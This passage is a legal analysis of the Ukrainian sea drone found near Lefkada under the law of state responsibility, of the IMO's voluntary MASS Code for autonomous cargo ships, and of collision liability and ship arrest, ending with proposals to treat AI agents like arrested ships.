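Early reports disagreed about what the drone was carrying. Kyiv Post's *Greece Says Ukrainian Sea Drone Endangered Civilian Shipping, Demands Apology* mentions detonators but no explosives, while the Swedish news agency TT's *Havsdrönare dök upp i Grekland* (2026) gives about 70 kilograms of explosives. Most later accounts give 100 kilograms. The Greek newspaper To Vima reported that navy experts thought the charge too dangerous to transport and destroyed it in a controlled explosion off Astakos, on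 the mainland coast.

Officials at first thought the boat was a MAGURA, according to the Reuters report *Greece investigating Ukrainian naval drone found in island cave* (Souliotis and Maltezou, 2026). Reuters corrected the story after UForce, a company that makes MAGURAs, said the boat was not one. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton, whom Schrijver cites, identified it from photographs as a variant of the Kozak Mamay, which Ukraine's Security Service has used in the Black Sea. He also warned that AI tools had altered many of the pictures in circulation. The Greek General Staff's technical teams later reached the same conclusion about the type, according to To Vima.

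### What the hull could prove

Photographs could not establish who had sent the boat because, as AP noted, Russia has also developed sea drones, and some look like Ukraine's. The Greek military had the boat, and To Vima reported that by 13 May the military had concluded from GPS data and serial numbers that it was Ukrainian and was starting to examine its software.

A serial number shows where a boat was built and perhaps who took delivery. A GPS log can show where it has been. Software may reveal the mission and the control link, but is unlikely to identify the operator. International judges have been cautious about relying on serial numbers. In the *Oil Platforms* case, the United States argued that Iran had laid the mine that damaged an American frigate in 1988, citing other mines in the area whose serial numbers matched Iranian stock. In 2003 the International Court of Justice called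 this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

The GPS data from Lefkada also needed interpreting. To Vima's first theory, based on the GPS system and battery consumption, was that a Ukrainian vessel had launched the boat nearby to attack a Russian merchant ship in Greek waters, and that the boat drifted off when the attack did not happen. The finished report overturned several early assumptions, and To Vima's headline then pointed to southern Italy. On 3 June a journalist asked the Greek Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman, Lana Zochiou, whether the boat had been launched from Italian, Albanian or Greek waters, and she referred him to the General Staff.

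The General Staff's central finding stayed the same through these changes. Ukrainska Pravda's *Greece lodges protest with Ukraine over naval drone found in its waters* (2026) reports the finding that the boat was Ukrainian, was "operating on Ukraine's behalf" and belonged to a wider operation against ships serving Russian interests. Other events make this plausible. Schrijver counts four attacks on Russia-linked ships in the Mediterranean between late 2024 and March 2026, and an anonymous Ukrainian source acknowledged the one on the tanker *Qendil*. Russia had little reason to hide an armed boat in a Greek cave, unless it wanted to embarrass Ukraine, and nobody has produced evidence of that.

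At the Greek Foreign Ministry's *Briefing of diplomatic correspondents* (2026) on 20 May, reporters pressed Zochiou on why Greece had not formally protested. She said the ministry was waiting for the official findings. But the next day the defence minister, Nikos Dendias, said there was "not the slightest doubt" the drone was Ukrainian.

### Whose act it was

Proof that a boat is Ukrainian does not by itself show that its voyage was an act of Ukraine. Ukraine would be responsible if one of its state organs sent the boat, or if private operators sent it on the state's instructions. The armed forces and the Security Service are both state organs, so Ukraine would be responsible whichever of them sent the boat, though which one sent it may affect whether a sea drone can be a warship. The Greek phrase "on Ukraine's behalf" would cover either service or a hired crew acting on the state's instructions.

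For four weeks Ukraine did not accept the link. Ukrinform's *Greece lodges second diplomatic protest to Ukraine over unmanned naval drone* reports that on 12 May the Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Heorhii Tykhyi, said Ukraine had no information about the boat and would help to investigate if Greece asked. Kyiv Independent's *Greece issues formal protest with Ukraine over naval drone incident* adds that he said there was no evidence connecting the boat to Ukrainian naval drone operations. Such a denial is easy to make when only a secret service knows the truth, and the ministry may not have known it.

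On 5 June Tykhyi apologised "for the incident" but still did not say the boat was Ukraine's. His statement referred to "a sea drone found near the Greek island of Lefkada", according to the English text reproduced in Skai.gr's *Λευκάδα* (2026). The apology probably falls short of adopting the conduct as Ukraine's own under Article 11 of the Commission's articles. But Greece did not need Article 11 if Ukrainian forces had launched the boat, and the apology is evidence that they did. Governments seldom apologise for weapons that are not theirs, and the International Court of Justice gives particular weight to statements against the interest of the state making them.

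### Which rules Ukraine broke

The clearest breach is of Greek sovereignty over its territorial sea. Greece extended that sea to 12 nautical miles in the Ionian in 2021, and a cave on the shore of Lefkada would be within Greek waters at any width. *Greek minister says mystery drone from a 'foreign state'* (Martin, 2026) quotes Dendias as saying on 9 May that the drone had been "retrieved outside Greek territorial waters". The Foreign Ministry's protest and every account that mentions the cave contradict him. If Dendias had been right, Greece would have lost its simplest claim and had to rely on the duty of states using the high seas to have due regard for others.

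Ukraine could not have defended the boat's presence as innocent passage. A weapon has no right of passage, and even if the boat was a ship, it was armed and idling in a cave, so its passage was not continuous and expeditious. UNCLOS lets a ship stop in foreign waters because of force majeure or distress, but that raises the question of whether the boat's presence was excused.

Neutrality is a less straightforward ground. Hague Convention XIII of 1907 forbids parties to a war from fighting in neutral waters or using them as a base for naval operations. A Ukrainian attack on a Russian ship off Lefkada would have broken the first rule, and hiding boats in Greek caves for later use would have broken the second. No one has shown that either happened. The boat attacked nothing and had apparently drifted in by accident. Supporting one side in a war does not open a country's waters to that side's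 weapons, so it would not help Ukraine much to argue, as it might, that Greece is hardly neutral because it has backed Ukraine against Russia.

The Greek Foreign Ministry protested orally and in writing in Athens and Kyiv on 28 and 29 May, and listed its complaints on 3 June. It objected to the boat's "illegal presence" in Greek waters and to the transfer of military operations to the Mediterranean, far from the front. The second complaint is mostly political. The high seas of the Mediterranean are open to warring states, and the law of naval warfare has no general rule confining them to waters near their front line. Greece had a stronger legal argument in May, when Zochiou said that putting a ship on a sanctions list gives nobody the right to sink it. Many tankers in the shadow fleet, which carries Russian oil in evasion of sanctions, fly the flags of states that are not at war.

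The drone endangered shipping, though Dendias probably overstated the danger when he said that a cruise ship hitting it would have sunk. Ukrainian sea drones hit three tankers in the Black Sea between 29 April and 3 May, and Kyiv Post describes the tankers as damaged or disabled, not sunk. It is also unclear whether this boat would have exploded on contact. A hole in a ferry's side could still have killed people, and nobody aboard would have had reason to expect an explosive boat there. Greece did not have to show that anyone was hurt, because a breach of sovereignty does not require damage.

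### Loss of control as an excuse

Ukraine attributed the incident to "circumstances brought about by the ongoing Russian aggression", according to DPA's *Ukraine apologizes over naval drone found off Greek island* (2026). It did not name a legal excuse, but the two candidates are self-defence and force majeure.

Self-defence justifies what Ukraine does to Russia, but Greece has not attacked Ukraine. Greece protested that Ukraine's right to defend itself could not justify these actions. Under the Commission's Article 21, a lawful measure of self-defence is not wrongful, but according to the Commission's commentary, the article mainly concerns obligations toward the attacker and leaves the position of third states open. Ukraine might have argued that a war of defence unavoidably has some incidental effect on third states. That argument is more convincing for debris falling near a border than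 for an armed boat some 2,000 kilometres from Ukrainian territory, the distance Schrijver gives for the Mediterranean operations.

Force majeure, in Article 23, is the excuse for a state that could not physically have complied. It has three elements:

1. There must be an irresistible force or an unforeseen event.
2. It must be beyond the state's control.
3. It must make it materially impossible to perform the obligation.

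The Commission had in mind cases such as a storm blowing a state aircraft into foreign airspace. In the 1990 *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration between New Zealand and France, the tribunal required absolute and material impossibility, not just difficulty.

The Lefkada boat apparently suffered a remote-control malfunction. At first sight this fits, because an operator who has lost the link cannot steer the boat out of Greek waters. The aircraft in the storm is in a similar position.

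The article has two exceptions, and both count against Ukraine. A state cannot plead force majeure if its own conduct caused the situation, "either alone or in combination with other factors", or if it assumed the risk of the situation arising. The first exception is narrower than it sounds because, according to the Commission, a state that contributed unwittingly and in good faith may still use the excuse, as long as its conduct did not make the event any less unforeseen. An ordinary navy whose survey boat lost contact after a freak failure could perhaps rely on this. But a lost signal is one of the first things designers of remote-controlled boats plan for, particularly in a war where both sides jam each other's drones. Whoever sent an explosive boat through busy waters on a remote link accepted the risk that the link might fail, so the second exception seems decisive even if the malfunction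 was nobody's fault.

Ukraine would have a better argument about another accident. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine apologizes to Greece over naval drone incident* reports that on the day of the apology a Ukrainian naval drone exploded in the Romanian port of Constanța, allegedly after electronic interference. If Russian jamming drove that drone into Romania, an enemy's deliberate act helped to cause the intrusion, and Romania might have a complaint against Russia as well. But jamming in the Black Sea is hardly unforeseen, and the same two exceptions would apply. Even if the plea succeeded, Ukraine might still have to compensate Romania for material loss, a question Article 27 leaves open.

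### The one-hour rule for mines

The law on naval mines requires minelayers to plan for loss of control. Article 1 of Hague Convention VIII of 1907 forbids laying unanchored mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the minelayer loses control of them. A navy that lays a drifting mine without a mechanism to disarm it in time therefore breaks the rule when it lays the mine, wherever the mine later drifts. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose.

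The convention does not directly cover the Lefkada boat, because it was written for mines that explode automatically on contact and the boat may have needed an operator's command to explode. The convention also applies only if every state fighting the war has joined it, and Russia has not, so any duty on Ukraine would have to come from customary law. Applying the convention by analogy is unfavourable to Ukraine, because the boat still had detonators, a charge and a running engine when the fishermen reached it. The boat's software should show how long it had been out of contact, but Greek officials have not said.

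A drifting mine may move a mile or two in an hour, while a sea drone with its engine running can cover twenty or more, which is a weakness in proposals to give both the same hour. A safer rule would require powered boats to stop and disarm themselves as soon as they lose contact, or after a few minutes without a signal. A navy might object that an enemy could then stop every attack by jamming, which is true of boats that depend on a link. The rule could let the software finish an attack on a target that an operator had already chosen, and require the boat to shut down in all other cases.

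### The duty to warn

Greece had another possible claim, not included in its published protest, that whoever was operating the boat failed to warn ships that it was armed and loose in the Ionian. A malfunction would not excuse this failure, because the operator presumably knew when the boat stopped responding and could have issued a warning, anonymously if necessary. No such warning is known.

The authority for a duty to warn is the International Court of Justice's 1949 judgment in the Corfu Channel case. The channel runs between Corfu and the mainland, a little over 100 kilometres north of Lefkada. On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the Albanian part of it, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain accused Yugoslavia of laying the mines with Albania's connivance, but the Court found this unproved. The mines were of a German wartime type, which was little help in identifying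 who had laid them, and the Court left that question unanswered.

The Court still held Albania responsible. It found that Albania's control of the coast did not by itself prove that Albania knew of the mines. But because Britain could not investigate on Albanian soil, it could rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. The judges concluded that Albania must have known, because the minefield was recent and close to shore and Albania kept a close watch on the strait. Albania therefore should have warned approaching ships. The judges based this duty on "elementary considerations of humanity", on freedom of maritime communication, and on every state's obligation not to knowingly let its territory be used against the rights of other states. They said it did not come from Hague Convention VIII, which applies in wartime.

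Albania's duty concerned its own waters, so applying it to Ukraine takes a short extra step. If a state must warn of mines that somebody else laid, it can hardly be free to keep quiet about an explosive boat that it launched and lost. A warning would have revealed the operation, but keeping an operation secret is a choice, and Article 23 excuses a state only when it could not comply.

The judgment applies more directly to coastal states. If Italy or another country knew that somebody was launching armed boats from its territory, it had a duty of its own toward Greece. Radio France Internationale, quoted by Schrijver, cited anonymous sources who said Ukrainian sea drones had left Zawiyah in Libya to attack a Russian gas tanker. If that is true and the authorities there knew, Libya's position is worse than Albania's, because it would have known of an attack, not only a hazard. Greece also has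 a duty, because Article 24 of UNCLOS requires a coastal state to publicise any danger to navigation that it knows of in its territorial sea. Athens believed other drones might be at large, and it would have to warn ships if it learned of one in its territorial sea.

### An apology as reparation

A state that has committed a wrongful act must stop it if it is continuing, promise not to repeat it if the circumstances require, and make full reparation. Reparation can be restitution (restoring the earlier situation), compensation for losses that money can measure, or satisfaction for any remaining injury. Under Article 37 of the Commission's articles, satisfaction can be an acknowledgement of the breach, an expression of regret or a formal apology, but it must not be out of proportion to the injury or humiliate the responsible state.

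Satisfaction suited the Lefkada case because nobody had been hurt and no ship damaged. Greece could have claimed the cost of disposing of the explosives, but it is not known to have done so. The *Corfu Channel* case involved both compensation and satisfaction. Albania owed Britain compensation, which the Court later fixed at about £844,000. But Britain had also swept the strait in November 1946 without Albania's consent, partly to collect the mines as evidence. The Court held that this violated Albanian sovereignty and that its declaration of the violation was sufficient satisfaction.

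Greek officials made three demands, and Ukraine met them unevenly:

| Greek demand | Legal form | Ukraine's statement of 5 June |
|---|---|---|
| A "very big apology" and recognition of the mistake | Satisfaction | Apologised for the incident and blamed Russia, without admitting a breach |
| An "absolute assurance" that it would not happen again | Assurance of non-repetition | Expressed an "interest in preventing similar occurrences" |
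| Removal of any other drones from the Mediterranean | Ending a continuing breach | Did not mention them |

The third demand comes from officials' remarks to the press, reported by Ukrainska Pravda and RBC-Ukraine's *Greece files diplomatic protest with Ukraine over drone found at sea* (2026). In the published summary of the protest, Greece asks Ukraine only to refrain from similar actions. This narrower request makes legal sense, because Greece can insist that armed drones leave its own waters but has no general right to clear them from the high seas.

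The second row is the weakest part of Ukraine's answer, because an interest in preventing something is less than a promise to prevent it. Ukrinform's *Ukraine apologizes to Greece over sea drone found near Lefkada island* reports that the statement emphasised Ukraine's commitment to international law and civilian maritime safety. Ukraine kept its freedom to attack Russian shipping in the Mediterranean and did not say how its drones would behave when they lost contact.

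Greece accepted this. Zochiou told Skai.gr that the statement said it all, and the outlet described Athens as satisfied. The two governments had reasons to settle quickly, since Greece supports Ukraine and did not want to help Russia by prolonging the dispute. Ukraine is not known to have claimed immunity for the boat or to have objected to the Greek examination of its hull and software. Zochiou declined to say whether Ukraine had asked for the boat back. Asking for it would have required Ukraine to say outright that the boat was its own.

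## The IMO code for autonomous cargo ships and its human master

Governments have agreed in the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code) that one identified person should be in charge of a cargo ship at every moment of a voyage, even if nobody is on board. The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the code in London on 22 May 2026 by resolution MSC.595(111) and invited governments to apply it from 1 July.

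The code is voluntary and uses "should" where a binding treaty would use "shall". According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), it covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume, not weight) or more. The committee asked governments to apply it to smaller ships as far as practicable. It excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service, so it would not have applied to the Chinese-held glider, the Saildrones or the Lefkada boat.

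IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) applies function by function, where the flag state finds the existing rules impracticable or insufficient, and does not use the organisation's earlier four degrees of autonomy. A ship with a full crew can therefore come under the code if software takes over one of the crew's tasks, such as keeping the night watch. For each function, the ship's documents should record whether a human or software carries it out, who supervises it and where they are. The drafters used the word "agent" for both humans and software "responsible for performing or supervising control actions", but under the code only a human can be responsible for the ship itself.

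### The plan for a binding code

The IMO intends to replace the voluntary code with a mandatory one. Work on it should start in 2028, with adoption by July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032, according to the law firm Hill Dickinson's guide *IMO adopts international safety code for autonomous shipping* (2026). Before then, governments and companies will report how the voluntary rules work in practice during an "experience-building phase".

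Several delegations thought the 2032 date unrealistic and suggested 2036, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. The working group conceded that the date was ambitious and kept 2030 as the target for adoption, but accepted that it might have to revisit that target. Experience is still limited. Japan's current trials, which the committee noted in May, use four ships and two operations centres.

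The working group ran out of time in May to design the experience-building phase, so the committee left that to its next session, along with a reporting template and the specifications for a shared database. That session is scheduled for 14 to 18 December 2026 (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*, 2026), so at the start of December the committee had not yet decided any of these points.

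### One master at a time

Under the code, a human master should be responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and should have the means to intervene. The master may be on board or at a Remote Operations Centre, from which people operate some or all of the ship's functions. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one should be responsible at any time.

The code allows a ship's master to be ashore, which settles, for safety purposes, a question that international law had left open. But the code is voluntary and cannot amend UNCLOS. Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, thinks the two texts are compatible. In his reading of Article 94, a master's legal authority does not come from being on the bridge. He does not, however, count the code among the "generally accepted" international rules that Article 94 obliges flag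 states to follow.

If there are "crew or persons on board", the master should be on board too. Read literally, this applies even when the only person on board is a technician repairing a pump. It also fits poorly with the chapter on search and rescue, under which an uncrewed ship that picks up survivors should give them a way to talk to the operations centre. The drafters presumably meant people who board as part of the plan, but they did not specify this.

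A ship should have only one master, but no provision stops that master from commanding other ships. The code allows a centre to run several ships if it has a separate manning document for each and a watchkeeping plan approved by every flag state concerned. If a centre with approval for one ship takes on a second, the flag state may need to review its original assumptions. The committee considered regulating which duties a master may delegate, but agreed that separate provisions on this were not needed at this stage. The number of ships one master can command therefore depends mostly on what individual flag states will accept.

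### Handover, override and lost contact

When command passes from the ship to a centre, or from one centre to another, the new master should have enough time and information to understand the situation before taking responsibility. Only one place should be able to control the ship at a time, and displays at the centre and on board should show which one has control.

The software may not use or change the voyage plan without the master's approval. During the voyage, it can follow the route and alter course or speed to avoid a collision without further approval. It should alert the master when conditions call for a departure from the plan. The master should be able to override the software from any place where navigation can be controlled. The override should be simple, work independently of the system being overridden and take effect immediately.

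If the ship leaves the conditions it was designed for, or loses its connection, it should enter a "fallback state" that its designers chose and tested beforehand. This may include dropping anchor. If an intruder breaks into the operations centre, staff should be able to cut the centre off, and the ship should then enter a fallback state or accept control from somewhere else.

### Thirty days of records

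The ship's systems should log enough detail to reconstruct its operations completely, including remote commands and automated decisions. Operators should keep the data for at least 30 days and hand it to the flag state and other marine investigation authorities on request. The existing rules on voyage data recorders, the shipping equivalent of an aircraft's black box, also apply.

Thirty days is a short time to keep the data when the 1910 Collision Convention gives claimants two years to sue. The code also does not list private claimants among those who may ask for the data. Investigators will probably secure the records after a serious collision. But if a collision seems minor and a bent propeller shaft is discovered later, the logs may be gone before anyone thinks to ask a court to preserve them.

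The code also calls for software to be "auditable and traceable" to the entities that develop, deploy or operate it. Updates that may affect a system's stability or security can require a new survey of the ship. These rules should make it possible to find out whose software was running at the time of a collision and who last changed it, but they do not make any of those companies liable. Another principle, that software should be explainable in "all decision-making processes", would be hard to satisfy with a neural network that recognises ships from camera images. Neves da Luz suggests a more workable reading, in which the people in charge must be able to judge whether an output is reliable under the conditions the system was designed for, but nobody has to reconstruct every computational step.

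### Whether the master can act in time

Neves da Luz's main criticism is what he calls a capability gap. A flag state can name a master, but this achieves little if the master lacks the information, time or authority to act. The master's information depends on sensors and screens that other people designed. The time available depends on the connection and the software's speed, and the master's authority depends on how the owner, the operations centre and the software supplier have divided the work.

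Two ships approaching each other head-on at 15 knots each close a nautical mile in two minutes. If the software first reports a problem when the ships are two miles apart, the master has four minutes to look up from another ship's alarm, understand what the sensors show, decide that the software is wrong and turn the ship. A large cargo ship responds slowly to the rudder, so even an instant override does not help a master who needs three of those minutes to see that he should use it.

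The code calls for operators to have "ample time and sufficient information", and requires the flag state to assess the whole arrangement before certifying it. But it does not set a minimum number of minutes or a maximum number of ships per master, so a flag state can approve an arrangement that leaves a master plenty of time for each ship or one that leaves very little. The code's standard is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, where officers on watch sometimes fall asleep or misread radar. A tired officer in charge of one ship may be less able to keep it safe than an alert officer ashore overseeing two.

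Neves da Luz wants the experience-building phase to test the hard cases, which would produce the evidence needed to decide the matter. These cases include handovers between centres, poor connections, competing alarms from several ships and attempts to override under time pressure. He expects near misses to teach more than uneventful voyages, which seems right, because a voyage on which the master never has to intervene doesn't show whether he could have. In May, one delegation made a related objection to the code's provision that lets flag states treat an operations centre as an extension of the bridge, so that the watchkeeping rules for seafarers can apply there. It thought there was too little experience to do this.

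Rescue at sea also tests whether the master's role is more than nominal. A master ashore has a duty to help people in distress and can order the ship to the scene, but he can't pull anyone out of the water. To help him carry out this duty, the code calls for a rescue plan, equipment that works without a crew and safe accommodation for survivors. According to Hill Dickinson, the International Maritime Rescue Federation says that important technical questions about how an uncrewed ship would carry out a rescue remain unanswered.

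### What the code leaves to other law

The MASS Code does not settle civil or criminal liability, or whether a state is responsible for what the software does. During the May session, one state asked for the preamble to stress liability, including possible strict liability (liability without fault), for ships with higher levels of autonomy. The adopted preamble does not mention liability.

The IMO's Legal Committee is responsible for that subject and is moving slowly. LISCR's *LEG 113 meeting summary* (2026), from the company that runs Liberia's ship registry, reports that in April the committee updated its plan for autonomous ships but rejected as premature a proposal to set up a working group at its next session. gCaptain, a shipping news site, notes that an earlier IMO review of its treaties had already listed the master's legal role, the duties of remote operators and liability for automated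 decisions as unresolved. The code deals with the first two as matters of safety practice and does not address liability.

The code may still affect lawsuits. A judge deciding whether a shipowner took reasonable care needs a standard, and Neves da Luz expects practice under the code to shape what the industry considers reasonable. An owner who ignored the code's advice on overrides would find that hard to justify.

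Certification is an act of the flag state, even though a private cargo ship's collision is not. If officials approved an operations centre that plainly could not control the ship, the state may have breached its duty under Article 94.

### A collision with four states involved

Suppose a 10,000-ton uncrewed cargo ship is registered in state A. Its master works at an operations centre in state B, and a company in state C owns it. In the territorial sea of state D, the ship hits a coaster (a small cargo ship) registered in D. The coaster is badly damaged, but nobody is hurt.

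A safety investigation looks for the causes of an accident and is separate from any criminal inquiry. Under the IMO's casualty investigation rules, A and D should consult on who leads it, and either can run its own. D has the damaged hulls and the coaster's crew, but most of the evidence about why the uncrewed ship kept its course is in B, in the operations centre's logs and the memory of the person on watch. If A has applied the MASS Code, its officials and D's investigators can ask the centre for the logs. Neither state can send officers to search the centre, because a state may not use its police powers on another's territory without consent. B's police can search it under B's own law.

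UNCLOS generally bars a coastal state from arresting a passing foreign ship over a civil claim. Article 28 makes an exception for liabilities the ship incurs during its voyage through the state's waters, including those from a collision. D's courts can therefore hold the ship as security for the claim, under procedures that differ from country to country. Arresting the master is harder because he is not on board. D can issue a warrant but must ask B to hand him over. B may refuse, and many countries do not extradite their own citizens.

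D has the strongest claim to prosecute, since the collision happened in its territory. Article 27, on criminal jurisdiction over passing ships, probably does not protect a careless master in B, even though it refers to crimes committed "on board" and he was ashore. The article limits when coastal police may go aboard a passing ship, but does not stop D's prosecutors from charging someone ashore for harm he caused in D's waters. B can prosecute him for what he did on its territory, if its law on dangerous navigation covers foreign ships. A can prosecute him under its own law, because Article 94 gives a flag state jurisdiction over the master as well as the ship. C's authorities can act against the company that owns the ship, for example if its managers knowingly sent the ship out with a broken radar.

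If the two ships had collided on the high seas or in an exclusive economic zone, Article 97 would have allowed only the flag state or the accused person's state of nationality to bring criminal proceedings against the master, or anyone else "in the service of the ship". If the master is a citizen of a fifth country, B could not prosecute him for the collision, although he works there every day. A could, but would need B's help to get custody of him. The drafters wrote Article 97 to protect seafarers from prosecution in every port they visited, and they assumed that a ship's officers travelled with the ship. It is doubtful whether a programmer who wrote the navigation software is in the service of the ship, so B might be able to prosecute the programmer but not the master.

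This makes the state that hosts an operations centre more important than the MASS Code suggests. The flag state, or an organisation it recognises, issues the certificate that the centre needs for each ship it runs. The code's chapters on certification and remote operations give the host state no role. A's real power over the centre is that it can withdraw the certificate, which would stop the centre from operating A's ships in compliance with the code. A could also certify only centres whose operators agree to inspections and whose governments promise legal help. The code does not require this, and a registry competing for business has little reason to insist on it.

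NUS Centre for International Law's *A new international Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* says the code could conflict with UNCLOS over whether D could have kept the ship out, because the draft resolution urged coastal states to let such ships in. The adopted version urges governments to facilitate the ships' safe operation if those governments are satisfied that the ships comply with the code and with "any additional measures" needed within their jurisdictions. D can set conditions for entering its ports. For ships only passing through its territorial sea, Article 21 of UNCLOS lets D regulate design, equipment and manning only to give effect to generally accepted international rules. A national law requiring a crew on every passing ship would therefore be hard to justify, unless D argued that the existing rules on safe manning already assume a crew.

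### Who was at fault

The 1910 Collision Convention, which would apply if A and D are both parties, bases liability on fault. If one ship was at fault, its side pays for the damage. If both were, each pays in proportion to its share of the blame. If the collision was accidental, or its cause is unclear, everyone bears their own loss. The convention abolished legal presumptions of fault, so the coaster's owner has to prove that the other ship was to blame.

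The coaster's owner in C has a straightforward claim when the cause is an ordinary human mistake. The master may have ignored an alarm, the centre may have had too few people on watch, or the shipowner may have skipped a survey after a software update. In each case the coaster's owner can point to somebody's carelessness, and the shipowner pays for it.

The difficult case is a collision in which nobody was careless. The software had passed its tests, the master had no warning, and the system misread the coaster's lights. On one view, there is no fault without human negligence, so the collision was an accident and the coaster's owner recovers nothing. On the other, a court compares what the ship did with what the collision regulations required, and a ship that failed to give way was at fault whether a person or software chose its course.

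The second view has some support in the convention itself. Under Article 5, a ship is liable for the fault of a pilot, the local expert who guides ships through difficult waters, even where the law requires it to take one. The owner is therefore liable for the errors of someone it did not choose and could not refuse, so it would be strange if it were not liable for the errors of software it bought. However, a pilot is a person, who can be negligent, and the convention extended liability for human fault without removing the need to show it. The second view still seems better, because otherwise an owner could reduce its liability by replacing fallible officers with certified software that made the same mistakes. Strict liability, as the delegation in May suggested, would avoid the dispute because it does not depend on fault.

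Whether the remote operator pays depends on who employs the staff. If they work for the shipowner, the shipowner is liable for their negligence in the usual way. If a separate company runs the centre, the shipowner is probably still liable for its negligence, because the centre navigates the ship on the owner's behalf. The coaster's owner could also sue that company directly, because the 1910 convention governs liability between ships and does not protect anyone else from claims. Hill Dickinson expects operations centres and software developers to face claims that once went mainly to owners, operators and charterers, and suggests that the industry may divide the risk by contract.

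The convention does not cover the software maker, so a claim against the maker would have to rest on national law, either for negligence or for a defective product. Product liability may be of limited use to a shipping company. The European Union's 2024 directive, for example, treats software as a product but does not cover damage to property used only for professional purposes. An injured sailor could rely on the directive, but the coaster's owner would have to prove negligence. The code's rules on logs and traceability could matter most for that proof, if the logs still exist.

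### The limit on what the owner pays

Even an owner that is entirely to blame may not have to pay for all the damage. The Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims, as amended by a 1996 protocol, lets shipowners cap their total liability for one accident according to the size of the ship. IMO's *Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims (LLMC)* describes one limit for death and injury and another for property. Both are in Special Drawing Rights (SDR), an International Monetary Fund unit whose value follows a basket of major currencies.

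The current limits took effect on 8 June 2015, as IMO's *Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims* (2016) confirms. AMT Insurance's *Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims* gives the property limit for ships of up to 2,000 tons as 1.51 million SDR, up from 1 million. Larger ships pay an extra amount per ton. In the original protocol this was 400 SDR for each ton from 2,001 to 30,000, according to Steamship Mutual's *The 1996 Protocol to the 1976 Limitation Convention (1996 LLMC)* (1997). The amendment raised the limits by 51 per cent, which makes the rate 604 SDR. For the ship in the example, the calculation is:

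| Part of the ship's tonnage | Rate | Amount (SDR) |
|---|---|---|
| First 2,000 tons | Fixed sum | 1,510,000 |
| Remaining 8,000 tons | 604 per ton | 4,832,000 |
| **Property limit** | | **6,342,000** |

At $1.35 per SDR, that is about $8.6 million. If people had been hurt, a separate limit of 12,684,000 SDR would have applied to their claims, and any unpaid part of those claims would have shared in the property fund.

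Suppose the coaster's owner lost 15 million SDR and the uncrewed ship suffered 2 million in damage. A court puts 80 per cent of the blame on the uncrewed ship. Its owner owes 12 million and can set off the 400,000 that the coaster's side owes in return, which leaves 11.6 million. The cap reduces this to 6.342 million, so the coaster's owner receives over 5 million less than the court found it was owed.

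The cap on the owner's liability is hard to break because the claimant must show that the loss resulted from the owner's personal act or omission, committed with intent to cause such loss or recklessly and with knowledge that it would probably result. A master's mistake at sea is normally not the owner's personal act. With an uncrewed ship, more of the important decisions are made in the company's offices, such as how many ships one master watches or whether to keep sailing with a known software fault. The managers' own decisions are therefore more likely to contribute to an accident, but the claimant would still have to prove that they knew a collision of this kind was probable.

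The cap is so low compared with the loss that the coaster's owner has a strong reason to look for another defendant. IAPH, the international ports association, points to Article 1 of the limitation convention, which lets the ship's owner, charterer, manager and operator use the cap, along with anyone for whose acts they are responsible. A company running the operations centre would probably be one of these, and its payments would count towards the same cap as the owner's, so suing it as well would not produce more money.

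The software maker does not fit the list so easily. It neither owns nor manages the ship, and a shipowner is not usually responsible for a supplier's mistakes. If the maker cannot use the cap, it could owe the whole remaining 5 million SDR, and more in a larger accident. Its best argument would be that, if courts hold shipowners answerable for the errors of their software, the maker is someone for whose neglect the owner is responsible, and so the same cap should protect it. That argument becomes stronger as the owner's liability for bad software widens.

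## Arresting the ship itself, and proposals to treat AI agents the same way

After a collision, the injured side's lawyers often pursue claims against the other ship before its owner, because the owner may be a company with an office in one country and a bank account in another, while the ship is in the next port. In most maritime countries, a court can arrest the ship there and sell it if nobody pays. A lawsuit against a thing is called an action in rem, while an ordinary lawsuit against a person or company is an action in personam. Some writers on AI want courts to have a similar power over AI agents, which are programs that use AI models to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction.

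### How a court arrests and sells a ship

Claims for a collision, a rescue at sea or a crew's unpaid wages attach to the ship as soon as they arise. They create a maritime lien, a right over the ship that the claimant need not register and that survives a sale. In *The Bold Buccleugh* (1851), a steamer sank another vessel in the Humber, and the steamer's owners sold it to a buyer who knew nothing of the claim. The claim could still be enforced against the steamer. Other claims, such as one for damaged cargo, give a weaker right in English law. The claimant can generally arrest the ship only if the person liable still owns it when the lawsuit begins.

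The claimant then waits for the ship to enter the court's territory and asks for a warrant. A court officer boards the ship and attaches the papers, often by taping them to a bridge window. After that, nobody may move the ship without the court's permission. The claimant does not need to know who owns the ship. Sir George Jessel, an English judge, remarked in 1881 that a claimant could win such a case even if nobody's name ever appeared in it.

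Most owners choose to appear in court after an arrest, because an idle ship earns nothing and still costs money. They usually offer security, typically a letter in which their insurer promises to pay any judgment, and the ship can sail within days while the case continues. By appearing, an owner also accepts personal liability, so the claimant can pursue the owner's other assets if the security falls short.

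If the owner does not appear, the court hears the claim undefended and can order a sale. The buyer takes the ship free of its old debts. The court then divides the sale price, usually paying the costs of arrest and sale first, then the maritime liens, then any bank with a mortgage, then the other claimants. A claimant who is still owed money must sue the owner separately for the rest.

### The ship as the wrongdoer

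Nineteenth-century American judges explained all this by treating the ship as the wrongdoer. The *Malek Adhel* was an armed brig belonging to a New York firm. On a voyage to Mexico in 1840, its captain stopped and fired on several ships without excuse. The owners knew nothing about it, but in 1844 the Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture of the brig. Justice Joseph Story wrote that the law treats the vessel itself as the offender, whatever its owner did. The Court let the firm keep the cargo it had on board.

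Story justified the rule as necessary, because it was the only adequate way to suppress such wrongs or compensate the victims. He did not think that a brig could have a guilty mind. He also borrowed an 1818 explanation from Chief Justice John Marshall, who conceded that wood, iron and sails cannot break the law, but said that the crew puts them in motion and the master speaks for the ship.

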